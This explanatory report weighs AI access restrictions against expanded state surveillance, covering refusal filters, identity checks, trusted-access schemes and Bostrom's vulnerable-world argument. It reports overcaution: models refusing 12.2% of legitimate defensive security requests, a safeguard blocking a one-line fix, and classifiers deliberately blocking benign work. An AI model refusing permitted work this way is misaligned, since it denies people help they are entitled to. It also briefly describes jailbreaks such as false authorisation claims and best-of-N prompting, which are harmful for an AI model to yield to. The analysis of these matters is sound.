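# Restricting access to AI to prevent misuse, and the risk of expanded state surveillance

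## What is the disagreement about?

Access restrictions on artificial intelligence limit who can use an AI capability or what they can use it for. They are meant to prevent misuse, which here means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for instance by breaking into a company's network or designing a toxin. AI companies impose most of these restrictions themselves by checking identities, filtering requests and offering some models only to selected customers. Governments have begun to impose others. Critics argue that restrictions do little to stop determined attackers or that they give governments a reason to watch more people, and they often argue both.

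Software security illustrates the difficulty, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. An engineer who wants to repair a program might ask an AI system to find its vulnerabilities, the flaws through which an intruder could get in, and so might a criminal who wants to attack it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a scheme for vetting security specialists, notes that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may lead to a patch or to a break-in. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), large-scale scanning and the analysis of malicious software among the defensive tasks that use an attacker's techniques.

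Both legitimate developers and intruders use AI tools for security work. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a blog post by an engineer who asked Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, for easy security improvements to their own product. The tool found an oversight that a one-line change would have fixed, but a safeguard then stopped the work. Applying for an exemption would have meant handing over an identity document, waiting several business days and giving up any special terms on data retention. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes an inexperienced intruder who told such tools that his work was an authorised security test.

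Asking users to explain themselves does not settle the question either. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 exchanges with language models from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request served a defensive purpose, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and none of the requests to analyse logs. Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of refusal, with requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" refused at 2.72 times the rate of neutral ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the paper behind these figures, reports that refusals became more frequent when a student stated that the work was authorised, although the same kind of statement had worked for the intruder. The data include no attackers, so they do not show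 how much harm the refusals might have prevented elsewhere.

A developer that cannot tell from the text of a request what a user intends can refuse everyone, help everyone, or find out who is asking. OpenAI chose the third option for GPT-5.5. It says that vetted defenders in its trusted access scheme meet fewer refusals from its filters, so the same request can be answered for one account and refused for another. Preventing misuse this way requires information about users, and most of the later argument is about where that information goes.

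### Terms

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. This excludes accidents, incompetence, and harm that an AI system causes without anyone having asked for it. They admit that the word is political, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Their list of misuses includes repressive domestic surveillance by authoritarian governments, so a state can misuse AI as well as prevent its misuse.

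Preventive enforcement means stopping misuse before it happens by restricting access, monitoring users and acting against suspects. The alignment-based approach aims for a similar result by training the model to recognise and decline harmful work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the two as separate layers. Training teaches a model to refuse or suppresses the dangerous ability, while access restrictions limit the ability to vetted groups and purposes. The paper adds a further layer, which much of this literature calls resilience, that uses AI to strengthen society's defences.

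The term "alignment" can be misleading here. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that advanced AI that faithfully pursues human goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since some humans have terrible goals. A model that prevents misuse must therefore refuse to pursue some of its users' goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods that do not raise the risk of misuse are possible in principle, but they still regard good governance as essential.

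User monitoring is a company's inspection, by software or by staff, of what its users ask and do. State surveillance is a government's collection of, or access to, information about people, whether directly or through companies. User monitoring can supply information for state surveillance, but does not always. For example, if a filter blocks a request and keeps no record, the police cannot obtain one from the company. A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, makes this distinction in discussing proposals for mandatory monitoring and reporting in the United States. It says that AI companies probably already monitor consenting users lawfully, but that people may reasonably expect to use the tools without fear of government surveillance.

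How much a developer can restrict or monitor depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on machines that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can filter each exchange, keep a log and close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights"), and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy. Users can then work without the original developer's safety filters, as ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, notes in a discussion of biological risks. Removing the filters may take little skill. Anderljung and Hazell report that deleting a few lines of code switched off the filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that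 their publishers labelled as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. The download count doesn't show how many people used the models or for what.

### The Misuse Chain and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell's paper became a standard reference for deciding when a restriction's benefits outweigh its harms. The journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), keeps the framework but states the conclusion a little more cautiously.

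The framework starts from the Misuse Chain, the steps by which an intention becomes a harm. Someone acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, the misuse does damage by some route, and society can then respond. In the case of a fake sexual image of a real person, a developer can intervene at the capability stage by removing sexual images from the training data, blocking such requests or declining to publish the model's weights. Once the image exists, a social media platform can detect it and stop it from spreading. Afterwards, the provider can close the maker's account and a court can punish the maker.

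The capability stage includes restrictions on access to AI, but also controls on other things. A toxin design harms nobody until someone makes the toxin, so suppliers can screen orders for the ingredients. The 2025 version adds DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request. Other measures at this stage support those at later stages. Anderljung and Hazell observe that if a provider logs who generated what, police may be able to trace an attacker or even act before an attack. They also note that a database of a model's outputs raises privacy concerns.

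Restrictions early in the chain tend to be blunt because nobody yet knows much about what a user will do. This leads to the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which almost every attempt to stop misuse also hinders legitimate use, and may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. The 2023 preprint expresses the tradeoff as the product of two ratios.

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

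Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a restriction does more good than damage when the result is above 1. (One sentence in the preprint puts legitimate use in the numerator of the Targetedness Ratio. The preprint's formula for that ratio puts it in the denominator, which fits the rest of the argument.)

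As an invented example, suppose that a system receives one malicious request for every thousand legitimate ones, and that a malicious request does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.5. A filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 12% of the legitimate ones, roughly the refusal rate that Campbell found. If a blocked request achieves nothing, the Targetedness Ratio is 7.5 and the product is 3.75, which clearly favors the filter. Now suppose that nine in ten of the blocked attackers succeed with another model, while the blocked defenders give up. The average effect on misuse falls to a tenth, the product drops to 0.375, and the same filter does more harm than good. Much of the dispute about effectiveness is about the size of this average effect on misuse.

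Anthropic openly accepted the tradeoff with Claude Fable 5, a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) that it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers, small AI systems that check each exchange, block requests to find vulnerabilities because the purpose is ambiguous. They also block some requests that the company considers probably harmless, as a deliberate "safety margin". After Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine programming. The announcement does not give the rate of these false alarms, so the ratio cannot be calculated.

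Three conditions strengthen the case for restricting a capability: measures later in the chain are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted way to restrict it exists. It is less clear how many of them must hold. In the plain-language summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell write "some or all", while the abstract of the 2025 version links the three with "and" and describes restrictions as warranted "in some circumstances". The difference matters for finding software flaws, where the potential harm is high but the opening case suggests that a targeted restriction is difficult to build.

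The formula also leaves out freedom and privacy, although Anderljung and Hazell recognise that interventions can impinge on both. Its two ratios count the legitimate uses lost, so a system that recorded every user's identity and history might stop almost no defenders and score extremely well.

### Two claims inside one question

Restricting access to AI could prevent misuse, expand state surveillance, do both or do neither. People often ask which of the two it does, but these are separate claims that need different evidence. The effectiveness claim is that restrictions reduce the harm from misuse below what it would have been without them. Evidence for it would be attacks that failed, came later or did less damage. The expansion claim is that restrictions lead governments to collect, or gain access to, more information about people than they otherwise would. Evidence for it would be new legal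 powers, new reporting duties, or a flow of user data from companies to public agencies.

| | Restrictions enlarge state monitoring | Restrictions do not enlarge state monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrictions reduce harm** | Both claims true: fewer or weaker attacks, and a government that knows more about people | Only the effectiveness claim true: protection, with information staying inside companies or within firm legal limits |
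| **Restrictions do not reduce harm** | Only the expansion claim true: attackers find other tools while governments watch more people | Both claims false: attackers find other tools, defenders lose time, and governments learn nothing new |

The same restriction might both prevent misuse and expand state surveillance. For example, an identity check might turn away an inexperienced attacker and also leave a record that the police later request. A filter that skilled attackers evade may run entirely within a company and give the state no information. Both effects can vary between restrictions and are usually a matter of degree.

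### Who holds which position

People who think restrictions work tend to believe the growth of state monitoring can be avoided, if they discuss it at all. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours giving new capabilities to defenders first and says this should work, but warns that blanket or permanent restrictions could centralise power and weaken resilience. LawAI's commentary says that governments should be willing to use carefully designed oversight. A stricter group wants nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. Its best-known advocates are the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, who propose tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models.

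In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues against that programme. She says it would be ineffective and would damage freedom if governments pursued it indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing any given capability keeps falling and enforcement would have to reach more and more people. However, she accepts limited delays that give society time to prepare.

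In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says both claims may well be true. He thinks the security risks are real and that a government could keep control of AI for a long time, partly by using advanced AI to watch for competing development. He dislikes that prospect so much that he says he would accept a good deal more misuse in exchange for wider access.

Many security professionals deny that restricting access to AI prevents misuse, without taking a position on surveillance. When the US government placed Fable 5 under export controls in June 2026, Katie Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that restricting such models hurts defenders and does nothing to impede attackers. CyberScoop reported that dozens of specialists signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris's objection does not depend on officials seeing users'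 data, so it is closest to the bottom right of the table, though she does not deny the expansion claim.

A related complaint is about power more than surveillance. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, argues that whoever holds a full model has far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service. Howard expects established companies to gain most, with an information advantage even over governments. That could happen even if state monitoring did not grow.

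Part of the disagreement is about how long restrictions should last. Toner reports that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when she presses them, that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, and that they worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control as about misuse. Her own position is similar.

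## What does each kind of restriction need to know about users?

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights for a year or two, as many of the people Toner spoke to want, without learning anything about prospective users. To restrict access to security professionals, however, it has to collect and verify their names and employers, which creates records that a government could ask for.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current safeguards by where developers apply them. Filtering the training data and training the model further both change the model itself, while monitoring and access control operate when people use it. The review also includes pre-release tests, which help a developer decide how to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Sorting measures by the information they need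 about users gives a different order, which should also include controls on chips and on publishing weights.

### Measures that need little or no information about users

Data filtering happens before a model has any users. The developer searches its planned training text for dangerous material, such as methods of making a virus spread more easily, and removes those documents. The trained model is then less able to help anyone with that subject. Filtering involves no user conversations, so it gives the developer no user data to store or hand over. However, a vaccine researcher loses the same help as an attacker, and verifying her identity can't restore it.

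Controls on chips and data centres apply to the equipment that developers use to train and run models. In a typical export-control system, a government lists the chips it wants to control, and sellers apply for a licence to ship them to certain countries. The application names the buyer and the intended use, so licensing officials learn which firms buy chips, and US rules make exporters keep their records for five years. Nobody in this process sees what a person asks a chatbot. However, customers can also rent chips in a distant data centre, and a government that wants to control their access has to make the data centre's operator verify their identities.

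Limits on open-weight release can also work without user data. The developer keeps the weights, or publishes only those of a less capable model. Some developers ask people to apply before downloading, which gives the developer a list of names but no record of what those people do afterwards. The indirect effect on privacy may be larger, because people who can't run a model themselves have to use a hosted one, whose provider can log every request.

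A developer can also withhold a whole model from general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. One participant, the financial technology company FIS, uses the programme to test Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems. Anthropic has since divided access in a similar way between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is on general sale. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three Mythos models, the latest from November 2026, that only approved partners can use.

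A developer that withholds a model must know its partners well, but it needs no information about the millions of people it excludes. The drawback is that it also excludes many defenders. Anthropic tells customers who want a limited-access model to contact their account team, which suits a bank better than a researcher working alone.

### Refusals and filters that read one request

In refusal training, the developer trains a model on many harmful and harmless requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones. All users get the same model, which needs only the text of the conversation. It can take into account a user's claim to be a nurse or a penetration tester, but it cannot check the claim.

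Classifiers like those on Fable 5 run outside the model. They score the request, the answer or both, and the provider's software stops the exchange if the score is too high. OpenAI tells customers who get unexpected refusals that the model may have responded but declined to help, or that a system outside the model may have blocked the request, slowed it down or passed it to another model.

Neither mechanism has to store anything. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes classifiers that check each exchange separately for business customers with "zero data retention", which means that OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. The one exception is for images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps and staff review because the law requires providers to report such images.

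Building a classifier may require more user data than running one. An older, undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train safety classifiers on conversations its systems had flagged. Anthropic separated those conversations from the user's account first, but reserved the right to link them again to enforce its rules.

Companies publish little about which of these methods they would use against each danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that its members' safety frameworks mention refusal training and monitoring inputs and outputs, but don't specify which techniques suit biological risks. Outsiders can't tell from these frameworks how much user data a company would need to prevent an attack with a pathogen.

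### Monitoring accounts over time

Some misuse only becomes visible across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy: someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the cruder example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. To notice either pattern, a company has to store requests, work out which ones belong together and analyse them as a group.

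Anthropic extended this kind of storage to businesses with zero data retention on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5. To use its most capable models, which it calls "covered models", these businesses must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Automated systems examine the stored exchanges. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open an exchange, for example after the systems flag it. Each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after the 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. For customers who reach the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the stored data stays in that cloud, so another company may hold it as well.

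Anthropic already stored individual users' conversations. When a user deletes a chat, the company removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, unless its automated systems have flagged the chat as breaking the rules. It may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The company can therefore hold a score for five years after deleting the text needed to check whether the score was fair.

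OpenAI keeps logs of requests made through its programming interface for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Approved businesses can ask OpenAI to leave their content out of the logs, but OpenAI can exclude particular models from this arrangement after giving the customer written notice. If it does so to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may store the content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. Axios reports that people with personal ChatGPT accounts, unlike some businesses, can't get zero retention.

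Anthropic and OpenAI are also introducing systems that leave the logs with business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version that sends warnings to the customer's staff. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem but doesn't see the text behind it.

The authorities can ask for any data a company has stored. Anthropic's report on government requests distinguishes demands for content, such as a search warrant for a user's prompts, from demands for account details. A subpoena may be enough to obtain details such as a name or an email address. Anthropic also answers emergency requests from law enforcement in limited circumstances. The report also counts preservation requests, which the authorities generally use to stop a company from deleting data while they seek a legal order.

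### Anthropic's identity checks

Monitoring shows what an account does, but not who is behind it. If a company closes someone's account, that person can open another, so companies use identity verification to make this harder. Anthropic introduced limited checks in April 2026. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Businesses add their legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, collects the images, and software compares the face with the document. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the images and Anthropic doesn't copy them, but Anthropic can open the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal.

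Anthropic's stated triggers for verification are broad. A user may have to verify when trying to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports a narrower description from a company spokesperson, Thariq Shihipar. He said that the checks concern a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and that verification gives them a way to appeal. He also said that the policy had nothing to do with the release of Fable or Mythos. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the written terms let Anthropic check many more people than Shihipar described.

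Anthropic's new privacy policy added this "verification data" from 8 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the policy covers only personal accounts. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the list of what Anthropic may collect, which includes the document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user, and a facial geometry template (a set of measurements of the face). The policy also covers age checks, which serve a purpose beyond preventing misuse.

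Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but its help page gives no retention period, and CyberInsider found none in the privacy policy. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data, share it for marketing, or disclose it to the authorities without valid legal process. An apparently older version of the help page let Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention. The current version lets Persona use it only to provide and support verification and fraud prevention.

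A user who fails the check can try again several times and then contact the company. Someone whose account Anthropic bans can fill out an appeal form, and a safeguards team investigates.

Many of the objections were about Persona. Founders Fund, an investment firm that Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Discord, a chat platform, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but changed its mind after users complained about the Thiel connection. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied that Thiel has no board seat and no role in operations or decisions. Security is a better reason for concern, since who invested in a company is weak evidence of how it handles passports. The Next Web reports that roughly 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a system authorised for US government use, though it is unclear how sensitive they were.

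Stolen facial data is a more lasting problem than a stolen password, because people can't change their face. Illinois law allows penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation when a company collects facial geometry without proper consent. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under that law.

### OpenAI's verification and trusted access

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that passing the check unlocked advanced models and other features. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, analysts at the research firm Forrester thought OpenAI probably wanted to block developers based in certain countries and tie each developer to a single organisation.

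OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current process, which has two parts. For business verification, an organisation supplies its legal name, address, intended use of OpenAI's products and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may check these details against official records and screen the applicant for risk. For identity verification, a person presents a government-issued ID and, if asked, a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may ask for either or both before it grants access to certain products or models. It also requires advertisers to complete business verification, so preventing misuse isn't the system's only purpose.

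Applicants rejected by OpenAI keep their existing access, but the company gives no details about individual decisions and says nobody can override a result manually. They can retry or appeal only if the process they went through offers it. The clearest figures on data retention come from Persona, which OpenAI also uses. According to Blaze News, Persona's founder, Rick Song, told a researcher who had examined Persona's software that it keeps data for three years at most and that OpenAI's policy is one year. In the same emails, Song said that OpenAI doesn't use Persona's facial matching against watchlists.

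OpenAI's trusted access scheme for security specialists, now called Daybreak, adds questions about a person's work. As OpenAI described it in late November 2026, the scheme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive tasks, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, and reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a system and research into vulnerabilities, and reduces refusals on stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

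An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the scheme. They must also secure their account with a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the applicant then goes through an identity check, which includes a government document and a "know your customer" check. OpenAI then reviews the application, weighing the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. After approval, the ordinary safeguards stay on until the user switches Daybreak on for a request.

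An identity check establishes who applied for access, but not who is using the account months later. Anthropic reports that some attempts to misuse AI models have involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers. OpenAI made the key compulsory for existing individual members from 1 October 2026.

Organisations have to describe their security work and may have to answer further questions after joining. To use GPT-6 Cyber, they must also register the internet addresses from which they connect. They may not share this access with their own customers, whom OpenAI has not vetted. Approval doesn't come with zero data retention, so the users OpenAI trusts most also give it the most information about themselves. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

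Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individual members from Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them. Its support staff can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

Some restrictions can't work without this kind of information. A request to analyse malicious software doesn't reliably show the sender's nationality or profession, so a filter that reads only requests can't enforce a rule about either. A company that wanted to admit only the citizens of one country would have to require passports or similar papers, because a driving licence usually doesn't give a nationality. A company that admits only security specialists has to ask about employers and projects, as OpenAI does.

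*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a way to limit how many people have to provide such information. Software would sort the model's answer into a risk category and then check whether the user has the verification that category requires, such as proof of affiliation with a research institution. In principle, someone who never asks about dangerous subjects would have nothing to prove, though the software would still have to read everyone's exchanges to sort them.

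### Comparison

The table runs roughly from the least information about users to the most.

| Restriction | What it requires about users | Who sees this | How long they keep it | Who else could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing to keep | Nobody |
| Controls on chips and data centres | Nothing about people who use models, but the names of firms that buy chips | Sellers and licensing officials | Five years for US exporters' records | The government already has the licence applications |
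| Limits on open-weight release | Nothing, unless people must apply to download | The developer, if it takes applications | Depends on the developer | The authorities, if a list exists |
| Withholding a model | Details of approved partners only | The developer | Partners' exchanges for at least 30 days at Anthropic | The authorities, with a legal order |
| Refusal training | The text of the conversation | The model | No storage necessary | Nobody, unless the provider also keeps logs |
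| Classifiers for single requests | The text of one exchange | Software | No storage necessary | Nobody, unless the provider also keeps logs |
| Monitoring of accounts | Many exchanges, linked to an account | Software, and staff in some cases | Often 30 days, but up to two years for flagged personal chats at Anthropic and seven for their scores | Cloud partners, and the authorities through warrants, subpoenas or emergency requests |
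| Identity verification | Name, date of birth, document and often a face | The verification firm and the AI company | No stated period at Anthropic, and one year at OpenAI according to Persona's founder | The authorities through legal process, and anyone who breaches the verification firm |
| Trusted access | Identity, employer and purpose, usually with monitoring as well | The AI company and the verification firm | As for identity verification and monitoring | As for identity verification and monitoring |

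## Why would restricting access lead to more surveillance?

None of the restrictions in the table requires a government to watch its whole population, but two arguments connect them with surveillance on that scale. The argument from necessity is that if a few people could cause mass destruction, limiting access to the means wouldn't stop all of them, so the state would have to watch everyone. The argument from escalation is that restrictions on AI will sometimes fail, and that governments will respond to each failure with stronger measures and then keep them.

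### The argument from necessity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom begins by imagining an alternative history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion or just to see what would happen. No government could remove all the glass, metal and batteries. Secrecy would fail too, because other physicists would rediscover the method.

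His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He describes several ways this could happen, including a technology that gives states an incentive to strike first. The one relevant to misuse is a technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. His reasoning for that case is roughly as follows.

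1. At some point, a technology will let one person or a small group cause mass destruction with widely available means.
2. In a large population, at least a few people will want to use it, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people "the apocalyptic residual".
3. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and attempts to change people's motives won't stop all of them.
4. A few successful attacks would devastate civilisation, so the police would have to prevent practically every attempt.
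5. To do that, the state would have to monitor nearly everyone.
6. The possibility of such a technology is therefore a reason to build the capacity for near-total surveillance.

The first premise covers weapons that take a small team to make as well as those anyone could make at home. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build one crude nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years. AI could replace some of the skill such a team needs or shorten the time it takes.

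Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" to show what near-total surveillance might involve. Everyone would wear this device, which has cameras and microphones, around their neck. Software would interpret the recordings and pass suspicious activity to officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, for a total of less than 1% of world output. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because they could see whatever people typed.

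Bostrom regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He endorses only a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance, meaning one that counts in favour but that other reasons can outweigh. The strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He gives no overall verdict on whether to expand surveillance, and he says very little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known.

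He explores several other measures without recommending them. One is locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. Another is a surveillance system that the state builds in advance but leaves mostly unused. He considers this because such a system would take years to build, while a blogger might publish a dangerous method within days of a laboratory discovering it. He admits it would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it.

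Bostrom suggests starting with much narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He warns that these would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

### How much would partial restriction help?

The fourth premise depends on whether stopping most attackers is good enough. Suppose that N people are able to carry out an attack and that each has an independent probability p of doing so in a given year. The probability of at least one attack that year is

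1 − (1 − p)^N

If a million people are able to misuse AI and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Halving the number of people with access lowers that risk to 39%, and cutting the number by 99% lowers it to 1%. An imperfect restriction can therefore reduce the risk substantially without requiring anyone to wear a surveillance tag.

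The result looks worse over a longer period. In this example, attacks happen about once a year without a restriction, once every two years if half the people lose access, and once a century if 99% do. Halving access delays the first attack but barely changes the chance of one within ten years.

Bostrom is also more pessimistic about halving the number of people willing to attack, which he estimates would reduce the risk by only about 5% or 10%. The formula gives a larger reduction because the example assumes that we know how many attacks to expect. Bostrom assumes that nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how destructive a new technology would be. The number of willing people is then probably either far more than enough to devastate civilisation or far too few, so halving it seldom changes the outcome. For instance, suppose the expected number of attacks could be anything from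 one in a thousand years to a thousand a year, with each tenfold range equally likely. The average yearly risk is then 54%. Halving access reduces it to 49%, and cutting access by 99% reduces it to 21%.

The effect of a restriction depends mostly on who gets round it. Suppose that 100 determined people among the million each have a 1% chance of attacking in a year, and the rest would never attack anyone. Without a restriction, the yearly risk is again 63%. If the restriction turns away 99% of the million but none of the 100, the risk stays at 63%. If it stops 50 of the 100, the risk falls to about 40%.

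| People who keep access | Yearly risk in the basic example | Risk over ten years | Yearly risk if the attack rate is very uncertain | Yearly risk if all 100 determined attackers keep access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one million | 63% | Over 99.9% | 54% | 63% |
| Half | 39% | 99% | 49% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 21% | 63% |

An identity check could plausibly stop an impulsive attacker but not one who has bought stolen credentials, so the number of accounts it blocks is a poor measure of the remaining risk. The formula also holds only if attacks are independent, but Bostrom expects the first attack to give other people the idea, which would raise p for everyone who still has access.

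### Objections to Bostrom

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper. He doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Their disagreement is hard to settle because the first premise is a forecast. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against it, since nobody has yet invented the equivalent of a bomb made from glass and a battery.

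The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the number of people willing to attack isn't fixed. He thinks oppressive governments radicalise people, so more surveillance could create more potential attackers, who would then seem to justify still more surveillance. If halving access also doubled p in the formula, the yearly risk would return to 63%. Ćirković's main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. He doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

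Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that governments can steer research away from the most dangerous ones. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's ideas and accepts that something like the freedom tag might be necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

The argument from necessity can also support restricting access to AI. If restrictions keep the number of capable attackers low, governments have less need to watch everyone else. Someone who fears Bostrom's freedom tag, a wearable surveillance device, therefore has a reason to want restrictions that work. The argument from escalation is about what governments will do when restrictions fail.

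### The argument from escalation

Its premises are roughly these.

1. Restrictions on AI leak. Other developers match the capability, someone steals the model, or users find a way round the safeguards.
2. Governments respond by strengthening the restrictions, not by abandoning them.
3. Stronger restrictions apply to more people and activities, so enforcing them takes more information.
4. Governments keep much of the new power after the emergency that justified it.
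5. Restrictions that begin narrowly therefore lead to a lasting growth in state monitoring.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out a detailed version of this argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, because its core techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from the public would have to restrict open-weight models, then restrict access to hosted models, and license what companies may release.

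Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to every intervention. They judge how "extraordinary" one is by three marks:

- It restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, such as AI companies instead of attackers.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they want for it. They rank voluntary pre-release testing of models low on this scale and call export controls on chips "modest".

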